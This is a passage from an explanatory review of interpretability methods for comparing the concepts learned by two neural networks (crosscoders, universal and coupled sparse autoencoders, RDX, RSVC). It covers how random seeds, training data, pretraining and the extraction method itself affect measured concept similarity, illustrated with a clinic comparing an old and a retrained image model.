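Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder with 1 million concepts to the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between four and five thousand concepts of its own, about 0.5% of the total, and most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared concepts had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those few thousand in a new way. Comparing directions makes sense here because fine-tuning started from the base model's weights. Networks trained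 from different random weights don't share axes, so only the ratio would be usable.

Crosscoder training also biases the ratio. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that crosscoders favour shared concepts, because a concept that helps rebuild both networks lowers the training error more than a concept that helps rebuild only one. Other effects of training can make a shared concept look exclusive to one network.

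The Universal SAE (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues has a separate encoder and decoder for each network. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen network, and every decoder reconstructs its own network's activations from the resulting code. After training, each encoder works without the other networks.

One USAE learned 6,144 concepts from three vision networks: a ViT trained to classify ImageNet, SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, and DinoV2, which was trained without labels. More than 1,000 of the concepts were active almost equally often in all three networks. However, a concept that is active on 500 patches in each network would be counted among these even if the patches were all different. A stricter measure is how often, when one network activates a concept on a patch, the other two activate it on the same patch. The average was 27% for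 DinoV2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. DinoV2 also had concepts of its own, such as lines converging in perspective.

### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two properties that such methods may be designed to achieve. Here, $E_1$ and $D_1$ are the encoder and decoder of the first network, and $E_2$ and $D_2$ are those of the second.

Translation means that one network's code is enough to rebuild the other network's activation, or $D_2(E_1(x_1))=x_2$. Concept consistency means that the two codes are the same, concept by concept, or $E_1(x_1)=E_2(x_2)$. Each has a training loss, which researchers add to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

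$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{rec}}&=\operatorname{mean}\lVert D_1(E_1(x_1))-x_1\rVert^2\\
L_{\text{tr}}&=\operatorname{mean}\lVert D_2(E_1(x_1))-x_2\rVert^2\\
L_{\text{con}}&=\operatorname{mean}\lVert E_1(x_1)-E_2(x_2)\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

The mean is over inputs, and the first two losses also have counterparts with the networks swapped.

These losses require paired data, meaning activations of both networks for the same input. Without pairs, one can only ask for each property in distribution:

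$$L_{\text{tr}}^{\text{dist}}=\operatorname{MMD}\big(D_2(E_1(x_1)),\,x_2\big),\qquad L_{\text{con}}^{\text{dist}}=\operatorname{MMD}\big(E_1(x_1),\,E_2(x_2)\big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two collections of vectors differ as a whole, without pairing individual vectors. If concept 12 is present in 10% of the clinic's photographs in both networks, with the same range of strengths, its distributions match, even if the two networks find it in entirely different photographs. Consistency for each input implies consistency in distribution, but not the reverse, and the same goes for translation.

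A plain SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input activations. A USAE is also trained to translate between networks, and a crosscoder builds in consistency by using one code for both networks. RSVC's regression effectively fits a new encoder from network 2's activations to network 1's concepts.

### When the two properties coincide

Dhimoila and colleagues prove that translation and consistency are equivalent when each autoencoder rebuilds its own network's activations perfectly and each decoder is injective, meaning it never turns two different codes into the same activation.

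One direction needs only the first condition. If the codes are equal, then feeding them to the second decoder gives

$$D_2(E_1(x_1))=D_2(E_2(x_2))=x_2,$$

which is translation. For the other direction, suppose translation holds. Then $D_2(E_1(x_1))=x_2=D_2(E_2(x_2))$, so the second decoder gives the same result for both codes. If it is injective, the codes must be equal.

The decoder in the two-neuron example is not injective, since $(3,4,0)$ and $(0,0,5)$ give the same activation. No linear decoder with more concepts than neurons can be injective over all codes. Such a decoder might still be injective over the sparse codes that occur in practice, so experiments are needed to determine whether the equivalence holds.

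The translation loss can fail to make the two networks' codes match. Suppose that early in training the old network's encoder assigns haemorrhages to concept 5 and the new network's encoder assigns them to concept 90. Each decoder can then learn the haemorrhage direction for both numbers. Translation works perfectly, so the translation loss does not push the encoders to use the same number, and the codes never match.

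Dhimoila and colleagues found this failure in artificial data with 3,072 concepts and only 384 dimensions. Training for translation gave scores of 0.99 on translation and 0.00 on consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.98 on translation and 0.99 on consistency. This is expected from the proof, because only the step from translation to consistency needs injective decoders.

A second artificial test had 56 concepts in 64 dimensions, few enough for a decoder to be injective. Some factors were common to both sides and others were private to one. Training for translation was enough to give 97.5% of the shared factors the same index number on both sides, compared with 2.5% for reconstruction alone. It also preserved 98.8% of the private factors, although the share of variance that the autoencoders could reconstruct fell from 99% to 85%. Aligning two dictionaries can therefore preserve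 what is specific to each network, but it can also make the description of each less accurate.

### Results on vision networks

The main experiment used 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and the same three kinds of network as the USAE study. The translation score averages five tests. Two measure how well the rebuilt activations match the real ones and how well they preserve the network's performance. The other three build a classifier from a few concepts, or delete the concepts that matter for some task, and check whether what worked in one network also works in the other. The consistency score uses the last three tests, run directly on the codes.

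| Training | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Reconstruction and both distributional losses | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| All losses, with 1% of the data paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| USAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
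| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Training for one property, translation or consistency, did not produce much of the other. Training for consistency left translation at 0.140, practically the same as with no alignment. The proof that consistency implies translation doesn't require injective decoders, but the implication still failed here, presumably because the codes matched only roughly and the reconstructions were imperfect. Experiments on two language models, Llama and Gemma, showed a similar split. Training for translation gave scores of 0.66 for translation and 0.31 for consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.23 for translation and 0.67 for consistency.

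The scores are not percentages of shared content. The 0.728 includes a score of 1.185 on a performance test whose scale can exceed 1, while the rebuilt activations accounted for only 47% of the variance in the real ones. The 0.602 also calls for some caution, because the dictionary that produced it scored zero when Dhimoila and colleagues ran the same three tests on its codes within a single network, which should be easier than transferring between two.

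The crosscoder's score falls from 0.794 to 0.000 when its encoders are run separately because its code is the sum of their contributions. If the old network's encoder contributes 0 to a concept and the new one's contributes 4, both networks receive a coefficient of 4, so the codes agree by construction. Other methods found considerable consistency between the same kinds of network, so the zero does not mean that the networks have nothing in common. Running the encoders separately is a harsh test because they are trained only in combination.

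Language models show a milder form of the problem. The method in *SPARC* (2025) uses the same few concepts for all models on each input but gives each model its own coefficients. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained it on four language models and compared it with their own method, which uses a single, randomly chosen model to select the concepts half the time during training. SPARC's coefficients correlated more strongly across models when concepts were selected jointly, but the other method's did when concepts were selected separately for each model. For one of the models, Gemma, the share of variance that SPARC reconstructed dropped from 63% with joint selection to 25% with separate selection.

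### A little pairing goes a long way

The Coupled SAE (CoSAE), the combined method in the table, applies the distributional losses to all the data and the per-input losses only to pairs. To simulate a shortage of pairs, the researchers kept 1% of them, about 12,000 pictures, and shuffled the rest. The distributional losses alone had achieved almost nothing, but with these few pairs CoSAE scored 0.732 on translation and 0.795 on consistency. With only 0.1% of the pairs, the scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544.

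Training on 1% of the pairs gave better consistency than training on all of them. One likely reason is that the consistency loss damages the concepts when it applies to every input. Within a single network, a classifier using only a few concepts was 32% accurate after training on all pairs and 75% after training on 1%. An owner with unlimited pairs could probably get the same benefit by giving the consistency loss a small weight. Dhimoila and colleagues report that a small weight was enough in earlier work on images and captions.

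They also checked whether the scores agree with human judgement. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, a volunteer saw the pictures that most strongly activated a concept in one network, then chose between the pictures for the concept with the same number in another network and those for a random concept.

For dictionaries trained without alignment, the volunteers picked the match 51.7% of the time, close to chance. In aligned dictionaries, they picked it 58.6% of the time for concepts that transferred badly according to the tests and 66.5% of the time for those that transferred well. The three figures fall in the expected order, and the difference between the last two is larger than chance would easily explain. But the volunteers still chose wrongly a third of the time for concepts that transferred well, so a good alignment score is weak evidence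 that a person would recognise any particular pair of concepts as the same.

### Looking only for differences

Kondapaneni and colleagues avoid dictionaries altogether in Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), the method that found the confusing styles of handwritten digits. RDX requires no training. For each input $i$, it ranks all the others by their distance from $i$, separately in networks A and B. It then compares the ranks $r_A$ and $r_B$ of every other input $j$:

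$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A(i,j)-r_B(i,j)}{\min\big(r_A(i,j),\,r_B(i,j)\big)}\right).$$

The division gives the most weight to changes among close neighbours. Moves from rank 1 to 101 and from rank 500 to 600 are both changes of 100, but the fraction is −100 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how fast it approaches those limits. Negative values mark pairs that are closer in A than in B. A clustering algorithm then groups inputs linked by such pairs, and RDX displays a small grid of images from each cluster. Swapping A and B shows what only B groups together.

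In one test, two networks were trained on a mixture of upright and upside-down digits. The first learned to give both versions the same label, and the second learned separate labels for the upside-down ones. RDX displayed groups of 6s, 7s and 9s in which the first network mixed the two versions. In a second test, the researchers described bird photographs by 112 named features and deleted "spotted wing" from one copy of the descriptions. RDX found a group of birds in which only the reduced copy mixed spotted and plain wings. Non-negative factorisation did not reveal the difference in either test.

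RDX also beat SAEs and other dictionary methods on the share of displayed pairs that really are closer in one network than in the other. This is weaker evidence than the planted differences, because RDX searches for exactly such pairs.

If two networks differ mainly by a linear transformation, RDX can first adjust one to maximise its CKA with the other. The differences it then shows are less likely to come from one space being a stretched version of the other. RDX compares every pair of inputs, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the researchers had not tried more than about 5,000 images.

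### Choosing a method for a retrained successor

The clinic can run any photograph through both its old and its new network, so it always has paired data and doesn't need the distributional losses, which are for cases such as unrelated collections of pictures and text. The networks in these experiments also differed from each other far more than a model usually differs from its successor, so the clinic should not judge its own scores against the ones reported here.

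With a USAE, the clinic could measure how much of the new network's activations can be rebuilt from the old network's concepts, and the reverse. If the old concepts rebuild the new activations poorly but the new concepts rebuild the old ones well, the new network has probably kept the old network's concepts and added to them. The clinic could not safely assume that concept 12 is the same in both networks, because training does not prevent one concept from having two numbers.

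It would need consistency for that. Suppose its doctors have examined concept 12 in the old network and named it "small haemorrhages". With a CoSAE, they could run the two encoders separately on new photographs and check that concept 12 is active on the same ones before using that name for the new network. A crosscoder is better suited to shortlisting concepts that the new network may have lost or gained, which someone then has to check. Its shared code can't show that the networks agree. RDX would be the quickest way to find photographs that the two networks organise differently, but it displays as many groups as the user requests, however small the differences.

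A clinic that expects to retrain every year might prefer a fixed dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze theirs and added further models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. For a fine-tuned version of a model already in the set, the shared dictionary reconstructed activations as accurately as an SAE trained specifically for it. The clinic could then compare every retrained network with the original under the same concept names. But two models may use a concept with the same name differently. When Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each concept affected a model's output, the scores for the same concept in two models had an average correlation of only 0.48.

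## How do seed, data and pretraining change what a network learns?

To see how retraining affects RSVC's scores, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the NABirds photographs and compared it with four other ResNet-18s, changing one part of the training each time.

### One network and four variations

| Second network | Accuracy of first and second network | Dissimilar concepts |
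|---|---|---|
| Another seed | – | few |
| No waterbirds (169 classes) in training | 34% and 25% | slightly more |
| Photographs of cars added | 26% and 37% | clearly more |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on birds | – | most |

A network trained without waterbirds has no outputs for them, so it can't be tested on the full set of birds. The researchers therefore froze every layer below its head and trained a new head on all the classes. The first network had no outputs for cars, so they trained a new head for it in the same way before testing both networks on birds and cars together. RSVC compares networks at the layer just before the head, so it still compared what the frozen layers learned in their original training.

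When cars were added to the bird training data, predictions between the two networks got worse in both directions. If the network trained on birds and cars had kept all the bird concepts and only added some for cars, its activations would still have predicted the first network's concepts well, and only the reverse prediction would have got worse. The extra data therefore seem to have changed how the network represented birds as well, perhaps because one layer of fixed size had to serve both tasks.

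Some of the differences made sense to a human observer. The network trained on cars had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang and another for features common to Mercedes cars, and the first network could predict neither. The first network had concepts for orange cars and yellow cars that depended little on the car's model, which is plausible for a network whose training didn't require it to tell car models apart. But the researchers picked these examples partly because they were easy to interpret. Other differing concepts, such as one loosely related to sandy textures, had no clear pattern.

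The evidence for this ranking is thin. Each condition has only one pair of networks, and the results are plots of all the concepts, without averages or error bars. A third seed might have produced as many dissimilar concepts as leaving out the waterbirds did. The first network classified only about a third of the birds correctly, and the researchers note that networks this weak have noisier concepts that are harder to interpret. The ImageNet comparison changes several things, since pretraining supplies different starting weights and over a million extra pictures, and probably makes the network more accurate. Some of the dissimilar concepts may come from that difference in accuracy.

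### Similar concepts but worse performance

The network trained without the waterbirds gave about a quarter fewer correct answers, but RSVC showed only slightly more dissimilar concepts than after a change of seed. Either small differences in concepts have a large effect on accuracy, or RSVC missed much of what the network had failed to learn.

Pooling all the classes could hide part of the loss. NABirds has 555 classes, so with ten concepts per class, a full comparison covers 5,550 concepts. If every waterbird class lost one concept, that would be only 3% of the total. Even if the similarity of those concepts fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the average across all concepts would fall by less than 0.02. A plot of all the concepts would show a slight increase in dissimilar ones, which is what the researchers saw.

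The lost accuracy may also be concentrated in the waterbirds, though probably not entirely. Suppose all classes have equally many test photographs and the first network was equally accurate on waterbirds and other birds. The second network's accuracy on waterbirds would then have to be below 5% for it to stay at 34% on other birds and reach only 25% overall. It probably got worse at other birds too, since it had fewer photographs to learn from. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report accuracy or concept similarity for waterbirds alone. Those figures would be the quickest way to find out how much the pooling hides.

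There is also reason to think that the last layer lost more than the concept scores suggest. The head of a ResNet-18 is linear, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the two networks' activations and $H$ for the weights of the first network's head, leaving out the constant added to each score. If some table of weights $B$ could convert the second network's activations into the first's, then

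$$A_1=A_2B \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_1H=A_2(BH).$$

A head with the weights $BH$ would therefore give the second network the same outputs as the first. The new head did much worse, so either training failed to find a good solution or no such table exists. RSVC's high scores do not show that one exists, because RSVC fits separate regressions for every class and covers only ten concepts in each.

Fitting each class separately can hide differences between networks that affect how well they tell classes apart. Suppose two species of duck differ only in the colour of their bills. One network has a concept that depends on the colour, and the other has a concept that responds to any bill. In photographs of a single species, all the bills have the same colour, so the two concepts vary together and their similarity is high, even though only the first network can tell the species apart. RSVC also includes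 photographs of other species that a network has mistaken for this one, but there may be too few to lower the correlation much.

The differences may also lie in small coefficients, as they did in the handwritten-digit networks that Kondapaneni and colleagues compared in the RDX study. Errors in small coefficients have little effect on a correlation when other coefficients vary much more, but they can change the prediction when two similar birds score almost equally.

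Treating each class separately seems the most important of these explanations, because it could hide losses in every class at once. Running RSVC on patches pooled from several similar species would test this. Until someone runs that test, the waterbird result is weak evidence that the two networks learned nearly the same things, and better evidence that a high concept score can accompany a substantial loss of accuracy.

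### Two seeds from the same pretrained weights

Many owners retrain by fine-tuning a pretrained network, and one experiment in the RSVC study is more relevant to them. Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the equally accurate DINO and MAE networks with a second seed. The new DINO and MAE networks had an average similarity of 0.80, the same as the first pair, while the similarity between the two DINO networks was 0.89.

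The pretraining method therefore made more difference than the fine-tuning seed, although it did not affect accuracy. This result is more reliable than the ResNet-18 ones because the comparison between pretraining methods gave the same average twice. But there was only one pair of DINO networks and no pair of MAE networks, so the gap of 0.09 is a rough estimate.

The seed alone had a considerable effect. When only the seed differed, similarity was 0.89, which is 0.11 short of a perfect correlation. That is more than half of the 0.20 shortfall at a similarity of 0.80. Part of the seed-only shortfall comes from the method, since even a network's own activations don't predict its concepts perfectly. The concept extractor can also have its own seed, which adds a separate source of variation.

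In this experiment, the seed affected only the fine-tuning, because both DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights. Two networks that were also pretrained separately could differ more.

### Pretraining a language model again

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models to add to five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed affected the whole of pretraining because it changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

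The researchers trained probes on every model to extract seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes did about equally well across seeds, and their accuracy changed similarly during training. So a new seed usually leaves the same linguistic information available. However, each model had its own probes, so the results do not show that two models store this information in the same form. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately.

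In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a model with only 3 million weights. For each of many tokens (words or pieces of words), they estimated how strongly each part of the model helped or hindered the prediction of that token, then drew a map that placed tokens with similar profiles close together. The same kinds of token, such as numbers and the beginnings of words, tended to occupy the same regions in all four maps. The maps differed in some ways, and a flat map can distort distances, so the study is better evidence that the seeds have a similar overall organisation than that they match in detail.

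Two models can hold similar information in very different directions of activation space. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared two 12-layer language models, each with 125 million weights, that were trained from different seeds. He aligned them by their read-outs, the directions that the final layer uses to score each possible next token. The read-outs matched fairly well, with the fit accounting for 81% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.81$). But the directions that held concepts in the hidden layers were 89.7° apart on average, close to the 91.4° expected for random directions. Repeated measurements within one model differed by about 20°.

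The models may still have had related concepts. If one network gives two inputs the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8), and another gives them (−4, 3) and (−8, 6), the second pair is the first rotated by 90°. The distance between the inputs is the same in both networks, and a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's. RSVC's regression can find such a map, although its penalty may lower the score when a concept is spread over many neurons. A method that compares directions without first aligning the networks would find no relation.

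Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect differences of this kind. Suppose that perfect training on unlimited data would always lead to the same outputs. They prove that the activations $a(x)$ and $a'(x)$ of two such networks then match up to a rotation or reflection $R$ and a limited error, once both have been centred on zero:

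$$\lVert a(x)-R\,a'(x)\rVert\le c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

The constants $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. $L$ describes the layers between these activations and the output, which may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. If they preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. The limit on the error rises quickly as $L$ grows, because the square root is 0.14 when $L=0.01$ and 0.46 when $L=0.1$. The theorem therefore explains how unrelated directions can hold the same content, but it allows real differences in networks that distort distances. It also assumes that the networks give identical outputs, which real retrained networks don't.

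A new pretraining seed can change a model more than further training does. Language models use attention to draw information from earlier tokens. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much attention each token in a document receives, then correlated these profiles between models.

| Pair of language models | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
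|---|---|---|
| Base model and its version trained to follow instructions | 12 | 0.968 |
| Same family and data, different size | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same size, different pretraining seed | 225 | 0.821 |
| Different developer and data | 85 | 0.755 |

The figure for seeds is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers scored those pairs on longer stretches of text. It also includes very small models. The ten largest models in the seed collection have 410 million weights each, and the average correlation between them was 0.900. This is still lower than the 0.968 between base models and their instruction-following versions, probably because an instruction-following version starts from the base model's weights, while a model with a new pretraining seed is trained from scratch. These correlations compare attention profiles rather than concepts, so RSVC might rank the pairs differently.

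Sometimes a new seed produces a broken model. Oskin trained nine ordinary models that differed only in seed, and just five were usable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of a similar model, three of which failed, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the others. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, only two were clear outliers. Oskin attributes his high failure rate to leaving out the usual techniques for stabilising training. Owners would normally notice and discard a broken model, but these failures show that changing the seed can have a large effect.

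### What earlier training leaves behind

Pretraining can leave lasting differences inside networks that perform equally well afterwards. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. A model switched from German to French lost practically all its ability to recognise German within 4,000 updates. At the end of training, it predicted the next piece of French text with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

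To look for traces of German in the model that had switched languages, the researchers played 500 German recordings to the models and compared their activations using a method similar to CKA. The similarity between models trained on the same language with different seeds served as an upper reference level, and the similarity between models trained on different languages served as a lower one. In the early layers, the switched model's similarity to a German model remained above the lower level. On a scale where the lower level is 0% and the upper level is 100%, the trace averaged 8.3% (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%).

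This trace was small and not entirely specific to German, since a model that had switched from English to French also showed a 6.3% trace. Relearning gave a clearer result. The model that had once known German reached 70% accuracy in German with 14.3% fewer training steps than the French-only model, and 12.8% fewer than the model that had started with English. Early training in German had therefore left something useful in the model that the test in French could not detect.

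Nearly all the similarity to the German model was in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers. RSVC's experiments with seeds and data examined only the last layer of the ResNet-18, so they could have missed a difference of this kind. The clinic would have the same problem if its supplier switched pretrained weights and compared only the last layers of the old and new networks.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found a lasting difference in the middle layers instead. They trained language models with 254 million weights, each on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical proofs, simple algorithms or sequences of brackets, and then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They trained a control model on ordinary text only. The logic model and the control ended with almost equal perplexities, 11.07 and 11.18. But CKA showed that the logic model's middle layers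 differed from the control's more than those of the algorithm and bracket models did.

The difference also affected performance on 17 tests of skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, where the logic model averaged 87.4% and the control 77.3%. The model that began with brackets averaged only 80.3%, despite having the same perplexity as the logic model. Judged by perplexity alone, those two models would have seemed interchangeable.

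### Do larger changes in training lead to larger changes in concepts?

Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude from their ResNet-18 experiments that larger changes during training lead to more dissimilar concepts. The experiments fit this description, but nobody has an independent measure of how large a change in training is. For example, leaving out 169 classes counts as a small change mainly because the resulting concepts were similar, even though it removes about 30% of the classes in NABirds.

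Where there is a natural measure, the rule does not always hold. Plantinga and colleagues varied how long their speech models trained on the first language. Extending this training from 3,400 to 5,000 updates roughly doubled the trace in the early layers, from about 4% to 8%. With longer training, the trace levelled off and then declined slowly, although one of the four language pairs behaved differently. Cheng and colleagues trained all their models with about the same amount of artificial material, but the effect on the middle layers depended on what the material was.

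Two other features of retraining may predict the outcome better than its size. One is whether the networks start from the same weights, as the two DINO networks did, and as base models and their instruction-following versions do. The other is whether the new data require distinctions that the old data did not. Adding cars required new distinctions, while leaving out waterbirds only removed some. Both ideas fit most of these results, but they rest on a few comparisons that used different measures.

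The clinic should expect high concept similarity if its supplier corrects a few labels and fine-tunes again from the same pretrained weights, and a lower score if the supplier switches to other pretrained weights, even if accuracy stays the same. To judge either score, the clinic needs to know how much the seed alone would change it. The supplier can measure this by repeating the old training with several new seeds and comparing those networks with the old one. If they score between 0.87 and 0.90, a score of 0.88 for the updated network would not be evidence that the new data changed its concepts, but a score of 0.80 would suggest that something besides the seed changed them.

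## How much of a measured difference comes from the extraction method?

Some of the variation a supplier measures between seeds may come from the concept extraction method rather than the networks, because the method also makes random choices. If extracting concepts twice from one unchanged network gives two different sets, a mismatch between an old and a new network may be due to the extraction alone.

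### Extracting concepts twice from one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of the same language model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed for the SAEs' initial weights.

Each SAE numbers its concepts arbitrarily, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They measured how alike two concepts are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose SAE A has two concepts and SAE B has two, with these similarities:

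| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A2 paired with B2 and give an average of 0.60. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives an average of 0.825.

The algorithm pairs every concept, including those with no real counterpart, so a threshold is also necessary. Paulo and Belrose counted a concept as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

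By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 concepts each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their concepts. Two SAEs with about 33,000 concepts each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched concepts only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's concepts still had no counterpart in the other eight.

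Many of the unmatched concepts made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. If the two SAEs had come from an old and a retrained network, someone comparing them might have concluded that retraining had destroyed this concept.

SAEs were more stable when they had smaller dictionaries, trained for longer, or used fewer concepts at a time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of only 15 concepts on a model that reasons step by step, using five different seeds. With the same algorithm and threshold, they matched between 80% and 100% of the concepts in each of the ten pairs of runs, and 93.3% on average.

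That figure may be too favourable. In the same paper, different concepts within one dictionary usually had cosine similarities near 1 with each other. If this was also true of the dictionary in the stability test, a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted many wrong pairs.

### Different directions for the same space

A larger experiment suggests that unstable concepts matter less than their number implies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 concepts, on one layer of an unchanged GPT-2, an early language model. For every concept in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a concept with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the concepts reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

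The average concept reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs, far above the 30% for Llama. The two studies used different models, and the Llama dictionaries were eight times larger. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test.

The researchers then deleted groups of concepts from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable concepts were active less often, so the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable ones. Deleting the stable concepts still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. A plain count of unmatched concepts therefore overstates how much two extractions differ in the concepts the network uses.

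The unstable concepts also had something in common across runs. Individually they rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same part of activation space every time. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one extraction finds the directions

$$(1,0,0),\quad(0,1,0),\quad(0,0,1),$$

and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad\tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any direction in the second, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so either can represent any activation in it exactly.

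Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism can produce unstable concepts by making artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions. They spread 80 through the whole space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but their concepts for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable concept in GPT-2 has the same origin.

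RSVC's regression is less prone to this problem than a search for matching directions, because a weighted sum of the first three directions' coefficients can reproduce the coefficients of the second three. But the extraction still determines which concepts RSVC scores. Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted concepts only once from each network, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with another extraction.

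### When agreement comes from the set-up

Repeating an extraction tests its stability only if the repeats can give different results. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a more stable kind of dictionary, in which every concept is a weighted average of fixed reference points taken from the activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the runs behind the stability claim had all started from the same dictionary, so the distance between two runs was zero before training began, and it remained zero afterward.

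Archetypal SAEs lost their advantage over ordinary ones when Brzozowski and Chung started the runs from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens of training, the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between nearest concepts was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

The same mistake could make two networks look alike. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study was able to match concepts between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models partly because all the SAEs in that collection had started from the same seed.

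Cosine similarity can also be misleading when activations lie far from zero. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect on the centres of activation clusters. The average similarity between different centres was 0.36 in Pythia 160M and 0.30 in the vision network DinoV2, and subtracting the mean reduced both to practically zero.

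### RSVC's settings

RSVC's results depend on how many concepts the user extracts. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts per class on 200 ImageNet classes. More concepts reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. Going from 10 to 20 concepts might, say, raise the number of dissimilar ones from one to four. The later concepts probably describe finer and noisier variation, which is harder to predict from another network. An owner who extracts 20 concepts can expect a larger share of dissimilar ones than in the published comparisons, which used 10.

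Adding concepts to a dictionary can also change what the concepts are. A large dictionary may split a concept that a small one leaves whole, as with the dog's ears and snout. Paulo and Belrose describe a subtler case from earlier work on SAEs, in which a concept for words beginning with L may fail to respond to "lion" if the dictionary also has a concept for that word. The L concept's coefficients then depend on what else the dictionary contains, even though the network is the same.

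A stronger penalty in the regression also lowered similarity in Kondapaneni and colleagues' experiments. The drop is largest for concepts spread over many neurons. Suppose 16 uncorrelated neurons each have a correlation of 0.24 with a concept, and all variables have a standard deviation of 1. Weighted equally, they together predict the concept with a correlation of $0.24\times\sqrt{16}=0.96$. In RSVC's formula, the penalty $\lambda$ removes any such neuron whose correlation is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, all 16 remain and the similarity is 0.96. With $\lambda=0.5$, the cutoff is 0.25, so the penalty removes all 16 and the regression can't predict the concept.

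Even with identical settings, the extraction may work better on one network than on the other. The DINO and MAE networks have the same design and the same accuracy on birds, but the reconstruction error was 191 for DINO and 657 for MAE. These figures are not adjusted for the size of the activations, so part of the gap may exist only because MAE's activations are larger. Kondapaneni and colleagues accept that differences in reconstruction error may explain some of their similarity results. An owner can check whether the extraction worked equally well on both networks by dividing each error by the total variation in that network's activations.

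### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Crosscoders can wrongly label a concept as exclusive to one network. The original version, from Lindsey and colleagues, applies that label if the concept's direction in the other network has shrunk to zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Most of the 3,176 concepts that seemed to exist only in the chat version were not truly specific to it.

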